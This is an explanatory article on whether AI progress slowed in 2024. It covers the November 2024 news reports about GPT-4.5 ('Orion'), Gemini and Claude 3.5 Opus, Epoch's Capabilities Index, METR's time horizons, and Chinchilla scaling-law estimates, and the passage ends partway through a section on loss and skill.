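# Did AI progress slow in 2024? Reported slowdowns, small improvements and the supply of training data

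## What did the reports of late 2024 say had slowed?

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within five days of one another that the newest large AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had expected. Many commentators blamed a shortage of training text, and some said a decade of rapid progress was over. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disputed these claims, and a long argument followed over whether AI was slowing down. People often meant different things by "slowing", and understanding the differences requires knowing how companies built these systems.

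### How companies built a language model in 2024

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

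Pre-training is the first and largest phase of training. Engineers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Post-training is all the training that follows. Companies gather human feedback on the model's answers, adjust the model toward the answers people prefer, and refine its tone. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which means it was trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

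Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions, and o1 used much more of it per question than earlier models did.

Two rules of thumb connect these quantities. The first gives the cost of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

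The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. The second rule is for splitting a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Under this rule, a compute-efficient model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule comes from 2022 work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

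Substituting the second rule into the first gives compute of about 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters should therefore be trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100 times as much compute, the efficient choice is a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. So companies that keep multiplying their compute also need a lot of new text, though the amount of text needed grows only with the square root of compute.

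They were willing to pay for this because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known ones for language in 2020. The formulas are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about the same percentage, so equal gains require more and more compute. These diminishing returns should have surprised nobody. It would be news if a large model did worse than the formula predicts, but the formulas gave little assurance that this would not happen. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the 2020 paper tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and the Chinchilla paper tested models of up to 16 billion. Neither paper had established that the pattern would hold for larger models.

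### Three reports in five days

On 9 November 2024, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati published "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows" in The Information, a subscription news site. Other outlets picked up the story within hours, including TechCrunch in *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024). The Information's article was about Orion, OpenAI's codename for its next flagship model. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) gave it a lukewarm review.

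Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the core passages. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship, released a year earlier. Employees who had used or tested the finished model told the reporters that it beat its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Some researchers at the company thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, and one employee said it was better with language but might not outperform earlier models at coding. This mattered commercially because Orion might also cost more to run, according to a source in a passage reproduced by The Obsolete Newsletter.

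*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that Orion already performed on a par with GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The rest of the run therefore multiplied its training compute by only four. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told TIME that compute had increased roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On those numbers, the scaling laws would predict a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had made over GPT-3. The comparison is rough, because a model stopped partway through its run is usually worse than a smaller model trained to completion on the same compute, but it shows that a smaller jump than the last one tells us little by itself.

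The article also gave a cause for the slowdown, which Digital Trends quotes as a "dwindling supply of high-quality text and other data". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that OpenAI had set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder in response, and had trained Orion partly on synthetic data, text written by GPT-4 and o1. An unnamed employee worried that this made the new model resemble the old ones.

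Reuters followed on Monday 11 November. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) cited three people familiar with private matters, who described delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to outdo GPT-4. The article described other problems besides a shortage of data. Large training runs suffer hardware failures, researchers may not learn how good a model is until months of training are over, and power shortages had held up some of the runs. The article also stated, without qualification or attribution, that AI models had "exhausted all the easily accessible data in the world", which was a stronger claim than its evidence supported.

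The most important source in the Reuters report, Ilya Sutskever, was named. He co-founded OpenAI, argued early for making models bigger, and left in 2024 to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase, and his quoted words are milder. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

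On 13 November Bloomberg extended the story to three companies, in a report that NDTV republished in full. Two people familiar with OpenAI's Orion said the model had missed the company's desired performance and, as of late summer, fell short on coding questions it had not been trained on. They attributed this partly to a lack of code to train on. Three people said Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two people described problems with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. One of them said it did better than the older Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

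Bloomberg's sources compared Orion with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was later and smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 that The Information used. Falling short of the smaller step would be a bigger disappointment. But the sources were judging an unfinished model, because OpenAI was still months into Orion's post-training when they spoke.

Everything the public learned in those five days about how Orion, the new Gemini and 3.5 Opus performed came from unnamed people. Unnamed sources are normal in reporting on unreleased products, and those for the three companies gave similar accounts. Still, readers could not know whether the same few employees had spoken to more than one newsroom, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg printed a figure for Orion's training compute. The named people mostly talked about the method in general, and many of them worked elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell of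 the AI startup Hugging Face, for instance, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people at most intellectual work). Sutskever had left OpenAI months before Orion finished its initial training in September.

One piece of evidence came from Anthropic's public website. The company had promised 3.5 Opus for "later this year", but by October 2024 the independent researcher Simon Willison and others had noticed that the promise was gone from some pages. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to list only available models.

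According to a passage reproduced on Econlib, the rumours seemed to mean that something had gone wrong beyond the diminishing returns that the power law predicts, but they were too vague to show what. Training might have broken down, the models might have trained normally but learned less than they should have, or the data centres might have been too small to train them for long enough. Only the second possibility would count against the scaling laws.

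### What the companies and their critics answered

Altman replied on X, "There is no wall". TIME reported that he was answering Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the approach, who had posted that his predictions of diminishing returns were right. OpenAI declined to comment on the reports. Altman gave no evidence, and his statement is compatible with everything the employees had said about Orion, provided that progress could come from somewhere else. He had already hinted at another source of progress on 31 October, when a Reddit user asked him about GPT-5. He answered that OpenAI was "prioritizing shipping o1 and its successors" and that limited computing resources made it hard to launch many things at once. Efrati connected this answer to the slowdown a few days after the first article, in a column for The Information, "Goodbye, GPT. Hello, Reasoning 'O'".

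Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had spoken at much greater length in an interview released on 11 November, two days before Bloomberg's story. Anthropic referred Bloomberg's reporters to it when they asked for comment. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he compares scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients of network size, training time and data. If one is increased without the others, the reaction stops. He considered running out of data a real possibility, because although the internet might hold hundreds of trillions of words, many were repetition or text written to rank well in search engines. But he would bet against data becoming the limit. Companies could produce synthetic data, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning produce something similar as they work. As a precedent he cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that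 reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from.

He expected scaling to continue because people had predicted limits at every stage, and each time researchers had found a way round them or more scale had overcome them. He acknowledged that this reasoning was "nothing but inductive inference".

An Anthropic spokesperson was blunter and told TIME that the company had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws". That could be true even if 3.5 Opus was too weak for its size, as an unnamed person told Bloomberg. A scaling law predicts a model's error, usually at guessing the next token. Bloomberg's source was talking about evaluations, which test skills, and a model can do worse on those than its developer hoped even when its error matches the prediction.

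Hardly anyone in the argument was disinterested. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars, and Amodei said that if it could not produce better models "we've failed deeply as a company". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in The Obsolete Newsletter that Sutskever's firm had much less money and hardware than its rivals and stood to gain if size stopped mattering. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen seemed to speak against his own interests, because his firm had put money into AI companies. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus quotes him saying on a podcast, days before the Orion story, that the industry kept adding graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training) at the same rate and was "not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it".

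Sutskever was more explicit in December, in a talk at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. He said that pre-training as we know it "will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while the data does not. "We have but one internet," he said. He also called data "the fossil fuel of AI", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The phrase that caught on was "we've hit peak data", which appears in the transcript at CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He stated this as a premise and did not estimate how much text existed or how much of it the labs had used.

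### Four claims under one name

"AI is slowing down" could mean any of these:

- **(a)** Larger pre-training runs return less than they used to.
- **(b)** The capability of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, grows more slowly.
- **(c)** Users gain less from each new model.
- **(d)** The supply of training data is running out.

The reports make four claims that can be read as a sequence, each leading to the next: the text runs out, larger models disappoint, the frontier slows, and users notice. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one can be true while the other three are false. Matthew Sparks's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (2024), a note from Georgetown's law school, goes almost straight from the first claim to the third, from larger datasets losing their effect to the possible end of "explosive, exponential AI growth". Marcus went from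 Orion to a likely financial collapse in a single post.

On (a), Amodei allowed that models might stop improving with size for reasons nobody understands, even with plenty of data left. Companies could then keep pre-training at the same scale and move their compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If that worked, frontier capability would grow as fast as before, and users would benefit.

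A delay in getting chips could cause (b) alone. Sevilla estimated that a model a hundred times bigger than GPT-4 would need up to a million GPUs, more than any cluster then had. While companies wait for buildings and power, the best model on the market may improve slowly, even if each larger training run still brings the predicted improvement once a company can carry it out. Users need not be worse off in the meantime if prices fall and the products built on existing models get better. Sevilla also noted that 33 months had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and only 19 had passed since GPT-4, so a quiet year was weak evidence of a slowdown.

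Whether claim (c) is true depends on what people ask the models to do. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may have had little left to gain after GPT-4. If later models improve at graduate-level physics and long programming jobs, capability can keep rising at its old pace without this user noticing a difference.

As for (d), the stock of human text is finite, and companies may well use all of it. Whether larger runs then bring smaller improvements depends on what replaces that text. If synthetic data is good enough, pre-training will keep improving models and the shortage will only raise costs. If synthetic data only makes new models resemble old ones, as the OpenAI employee feared, then (d) does lead to (a).

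Some people at the time distinguished between these claims. Lovely wrote that the reports described a plateau in the returns to pre-training, which is a narrower claim than that deep learning (the use of large neural networks in general) had hit a wall. He still expected progress to be slower than before. DeepLearning.AI accepted that the scaling curves might be flattening but saw no slowdown in overall progress. Sutskever gave (d) its slogan in a talk, but he spent much of that talk describing the superintelligence he expected to come next.

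## Did measured progress slow in 2024?

Measurement can most directly test claim (b), that the capability of frontier models grew more slowly, but the measure has to work across several generations of models. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a common scoring rule) do this poorly. An easy benchmark stops separating the good models once they all score near 100%, and every early model scores zero on a hard one. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of about equal difficulty can measure small differences, but only between models near that level. Spreading the same number of questions across many levels of difficulty covers a wider range of models, but the result is noisy because there are few questions at each level.

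Two research groups, Epoch AI and METR, have built measures of AI progress that cover 2023 and 2024. On both measures, the best models improved little for about a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, then improved quickly during 2024.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score for general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model m has a capability C, that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that these three numbers determine the model's score:

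score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models on either side of that point. For example, on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 125.8 should score 40%, and a model with a capability of 142.3 should score 77%. With a slope of 0.3, the same models should score 22% and 98%.

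The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In exams, it gives the probability that a candidate answers a single question correctly. Ho and colleagues applied it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because developers often don't publish results for individual questions.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program then searched for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores, so nobody had to set the difficulties by hand. This works because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one were tested on the same easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one on the same hard benchmark, the program can put the old and new models on one scale even though they have no benchmark in common.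 The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. On any one benchmark, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so the scores don't depend on any assumption about how fast models improve.

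### From GPT-4 to o1

Epoch AI has published a table of scores, calculated with data up to December 2025. These are the entries that matter most for 2024:

| Model | Release | ECI | Epoch's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 |
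| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7–139.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.1 | 129.0–139.1 |
| GPT-4o, new version | November 2024 | 129.8 | 120.6–133.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |

OpenAI gained 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, or about 2 points a year. It gained 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, or about 23 points a year. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to o1, the rate was about 9 points a year. The same table can therefore show slow or fast progress, depending on which models are compared.

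Orion belonged to the GPT series, which was in fact improving very slowly by November 2024. GPT-4o gained only about 1.5 points between its May and November versions, and the November version scored just 4 points higher than the GPT-4 of 20 months earlier. Anyone who judged progress by GPT models had good reason to think it was stalling. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, gained about 4 points between its June and October versions.

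On Epoch's figures, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May, outscores the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the Claude model did not set a record when it came out. But the Gemini score may include results from a later version, which would make the May date too early and the jump in May smaller than it looks. Epoch lists only one Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it lists two versions of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, from May and September, whose scores are 7.5 points apart.

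The slowest progress in the table came before 2024. No model in the table beat GPT-4's score until Claude 3 Opus, fifty weeks later, and it did so by less than a point.

### Epoch's search for a bend in the trend

Epoch tested for a change of pace statistically, which is more reliable than comparing pairs of models picked by eye. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they came out. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two straight lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The errors were smallest with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

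A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Statisticians correct for this with criteria that penalise each extra number, and the bent line still scored better on the two that Epoch used. Lower scores are better, and the bent line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, the more lenient criterion, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. By Epoch's conversion, AIC favours the bend by a factor of 13.5 and BIC by a factor of 5.7. This is decent evidence for a bend, though far from overwhelming.

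Epoch then checked how much the answer depended on which models happened to be in the data. It drew new datasets at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and refitted the lines each time. The bent line won on AIC in 90% of the draws and on BIC in about 80%. The draws also gave 90% intervals:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
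| Slope after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1, so a slowdown across the bend is very unlikely on this method. The date of the bend is much less certain. Its interval runs from three days after the release of GPT-4 to a date before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models therefore seem unlikely to have caused the change, but the method may have dated it too early because it fits two lines that have to meet. If the record jumped when o1-preview was released in September, the best-fitting line would have to start rising months earlier.

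In an earlier analysis, Ho and colleagues also found a bend in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This fell just short of the doubling they had required to count an acceleration as detected. When they tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. A bend found this way is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't strong evidence by itself.

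### Speeding up, or making up for a pause?

Six of the 17 points from Epoch's table fall before the bend and eleven after it. Four of those six are for models older than GPT-4, and their scores are very rough. The earliest, DeepMind's Gopher of December 2021, scored 104.0, with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch warns against relying on point estimates from before 2023.

If those early scores are taken at face value, the record rose from 104.0 to 125.8 between Gopher and GPT-4, or about 17 points a year, which is slightly faster than the pace after the bend. It then rose by about 1.5 points over the next 13 months. The earlier line's slope of 8.3 averages these two periods. The data therefore also fit a steady pace of about 15 points a year, interrupted by a long pause after GPT-4. Epoch compared a one-line fit with a two-line fit, and neither can represent a pause with the same pace before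 and after it.

Saying that AI progress doubled in speed in the years around 2024 leads to quite different expectations from saying that it resumed after a pause. The difference matters less for 2024 itself, because in both accounts the frontier was moving faster at the end of the year than at the start.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability that Epoch built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. One curve was a straight line, one was a line with a possible bend, and one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five curved upward by varying amounts, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity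 at a fixed date.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, compared its predictions with the results from the following six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. This is stricter than fitting all the data at once, because a curve's bend can't be chosen to match the results it is tested against.

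On three of the metrics, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This supports the idea that the record jumped in late 2024 and links the faster pace to reasoning models. It doesn't show which feature was responsible, because within a few months developers had begun training with more reinforcement learning, using more computation on each answer and having models write out intermediate steps. Several of the upward curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine precisely how fast the growth was.

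WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggested that this was because the benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also pointed out that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the first is right, part of the speed-up in 2024 was specific to the kinds of work that companies had chosen to train for.

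### METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has a measure that is easier to picture, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, the same shape as in the ECI, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 40 minutes means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 40 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually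 much less.

In January 2026 METR moved from a set of 170 tasks to a new set of 228. It recalculated values for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested, so many of the 2024 models have a value only on the old set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a figure for o1 from the April 2026 version of METR's chart. The older values below come from Epoch's copy of METR's data.

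| Model | Release | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.2 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29.6 minutes | – |
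| GPT-4o, new version | November 2024 | 9.2 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 minutes | about 40 minutes |

These estimates are noisy too. METR's interval for o1 on the old tasks runs from 18 to 84 minutes, and its interval for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 14 to 59 minutes. But the pattern looks a lot like the one in the ECI. GPT-4o was hardly better than the GPT-4 models of 2023, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1 did much better.

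METR's measure shows no slowdown in 2024 on either the old or the new set of tasks. From GPT-4 Turbo to o1, the horizon doubled about every six months on the old set and about every four months on the new one. METR's long-run average since 2019 is one doubling every 196 days, a little over six months, so the pace in 2024 was about normal on the old tasks and much faster than normal on the new ones. If one starts from the original GPT-4 instead, and so includes the flat months of 2023, the doubling time was between six and seven and a half months, which is also close to the average, so the gains of 2024 roughly made up for the quiet year before.

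The figures quoted as proof that AI progress accelerated in 2024 mostly reflect later progress. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, doubles every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024, but both periods run to the end of 2025. In early 2025, when METR first raised the possibility of an acceleration, it had only six data points, according to the forum essay *METR Time Horizons*. The essay puts the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year by January 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. A commenter on the essay reads METR's chart of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time as showing stagnation after GPT-4, then fast growth as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier growth rate.

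METR also acknowledged how much its trend depends on the choice of tasks. Part of the faster growth on the new set came from lower estimates for older models. Its estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although none of the models had changed. In March 2026 METR corrected another mistake in its calculations, so the January values in the table may be slightly off.

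METR's tasks have become too easy for the best current models, and METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. This problem hardly affects the 2024 results, because models then had horizons of 5 to 40 minutes and METR's tasks include plenty that are shorter or longer than that.

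In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's whole approach, arguing that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Artificial tasks are a good reason not to equate a 40-minute horizon with 40 minutes of somebody's job. The second objection matters less for the trend. If the people METR timed were too slow by a constant factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

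### What the scores can bear

The intervals in Epoch's table are wide enough to leave most of the early trend uncertain. GPT-4's true score could be anywhere from about 115 to 133. If it was near the bottom of that range, GPT-4o was a large improvement, and there was no pause in 2023. If it was near the top, GPT-4o may have been no improvement at all. Epoch's resampling doesn't remove this uncertainty because, as Epoch describes it, the draws changed which models were in the data but not their scores. The trend is much clearer at the end of 2024. The bottom of o1's interval is above the top of every earlier model's interval in the table, so o1 was almost certainly a real improvement on these benchmarks.

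A more basic objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, one unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If Lewis is right, we can use benchmarks to find out that one model is better than another, but not how much better. We then can't say that progress is accelerating or that it is hitting a wall, because both claims compare the sizes of improvements.

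He's right that the scale is a choice, as METR's measure shows. Growth from GPT-4 to o1 looks explosive when measured in minutes but about average when measured in doublings. The same gains could look steady or even slow on some other scale. But for progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to be as fast as progress from GPT-4o to o1, each ECI point below GPT-4o's level would have to represent as much progress as about eleven points above it, which is hard to believe. To cancel Epoch's smaller ratio of 1.85, each point before the bend would only have to represent as much progress as a little under two points after it, and it's easy to imagine that the index is off by that much.

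Stretching the scale doesn't change the order in which models set records. After GPT-4, no model beat the record for fifty weeks, and then models broke it on six different dates in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more companies were releasing models by then and some of the new records were well within the margin of error. But it is still some evidence that progress at the frontier was not coming to a stop.

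The range of subjects the benchmarks cover probably limits the result more than Epoch's method of scaling them does. Ho and colleagues say that their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and METR's tasks are nearly all about software. The acceleration that Epoch's April 2026 study found on three metrics was concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both subjects automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have focused their training on them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends for other kinds of task, though at very different levels, but warns that the data for many of those tasks are less robust. Nobody has shown that the models improved faster in 2024 than in 2023 at, for example, writing or judgement.

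### Claim (b) in 2024

The highest score in Epoch's table rose 16.5 points during 2024, from GPT-4's 125.8 to o1's 142.3. In 2023 it had risen about 7 points, all in one step in March. For the abilities these benchmarks test, (b) is therefore wrong about calendar year 2024. It fairly describes the twelve to fourteen months after GPT-4, but that period ended about half a year before the newspapers reported a slowdown.

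Part of that gain came from o1's use of more compute at inference. That part still counts when measuring how capable the best models were, but the improvement for a given amount of inference compute was smaller.

The case for a slowdown looks stronger without the reasoning models. The best non-reasoning model of 2024, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 8 points above GPT-4 after 19 months. That is a rate of about 5 points a year, compared with 8.3 for Epoch's trend line for the period before April 2024. Given the uncertainty intervals, this difference may be just noise. Still, it fits what OpenAI employees said about Orion, and it means that the strong result for 2024 depends heavily on reasoning models. According to Ho and colleagues, extending a straight line through the ECI record at the start of September 2024 would have given a slightly low forecast for the following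 year. Every model that raised the record in that year was a reasoning model.

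## Why did the larger models disappoint?

The scaling laws predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a published formula gives a rough estimate of how much smaller. This is relevant to claim (a), that larger pre-training runs yield smaller improvements than they used to.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their errors:

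loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

A loss of zero would require perfect guesses, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. The 1.69 is the loss from this unpredictability, and it would remain even for an ideal model trained on endless text. The term with N is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

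This formula implies diminishing returns. Making a model ten times larger divides the N term by about 2.2, and training it on ten times as much text divides the D term by about 1.9. The next tenfold increase divides them by the same numbers again, but both terms are already smaller, so they fall by less, and the 1.69 stays the same.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula by reading about 240 data points off a chart in the original paper, converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. The published formula fitted them poorly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponent of D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes a real difference when D is in the hundreds of billions. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values. The corrected formula is:

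loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The original formula implies that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula implies about 20, which matches the usual rule of thumb. It also has a higher floor, which leaves less room for improvement through scale. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same kind of formula to models trained on another collection of web text and finds a floor of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353 for both terms.

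### How big should the next step have been?

The table applies the original formula to three compute-efficient models, each with 20 tokens per parameter. The last column uses the corrected formula instead.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall in loss | Fall, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (roughly GPT-3) | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 1.963 | – | – |
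| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (roughly GPT-4) | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.835 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 1.793 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

On either formula, the next drop in loss should have been about a third as large as the last one, partly because compute increased tenfold instead of about 67-fold. But even another 67-fold increase would have lowered the loss by only about 0.07 on the original formula, roughly half as much as before.

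GPT-3's successor could also easily improve on it by training on more text per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes as undertrained. Developers at the time were following OpenAI's 2020 advice, which was to use ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. For GPT-3's proportions, the original formula predicts a loss about 0.04 higher than for a compute-efficient model trained with the same compute, and the corrected formula predicts about 0.015 higher. Better proportions could therefore bring a one-time gain. On the original formula, that gain was nearly as large as the one from the tenfold increase in compute after GPT-4.

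These predictions extrapolate the formula a long way. In one of the original paper's main sets of experiments, the largest training budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the last row of the table assumes about 67,000 times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that when the formula is fitted to the smaller runs in Hoffmann's data, its predictions for the larger runs become less accurate as the gap in compute widens. The refits give similar results, but they all use the same form of equation, so they could all be wrong at this scale. There is little reason to trust the exact losses, but the general conclusion that a tenfold step after GPT-4 would bring much less than the step before it depends only on returns continuing to diminish roughly as they had.

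### Why loss doesn't translate directly into skill

A fall of 0.04 in loss makes almost no difference to how well a model predicts tokens. Under the original formula, the typical probability of the right token rises from 14.0% for the first model in the table to 16.0% for the second and 16.6% for the third. But people buy models for tasks other than predicting web text.

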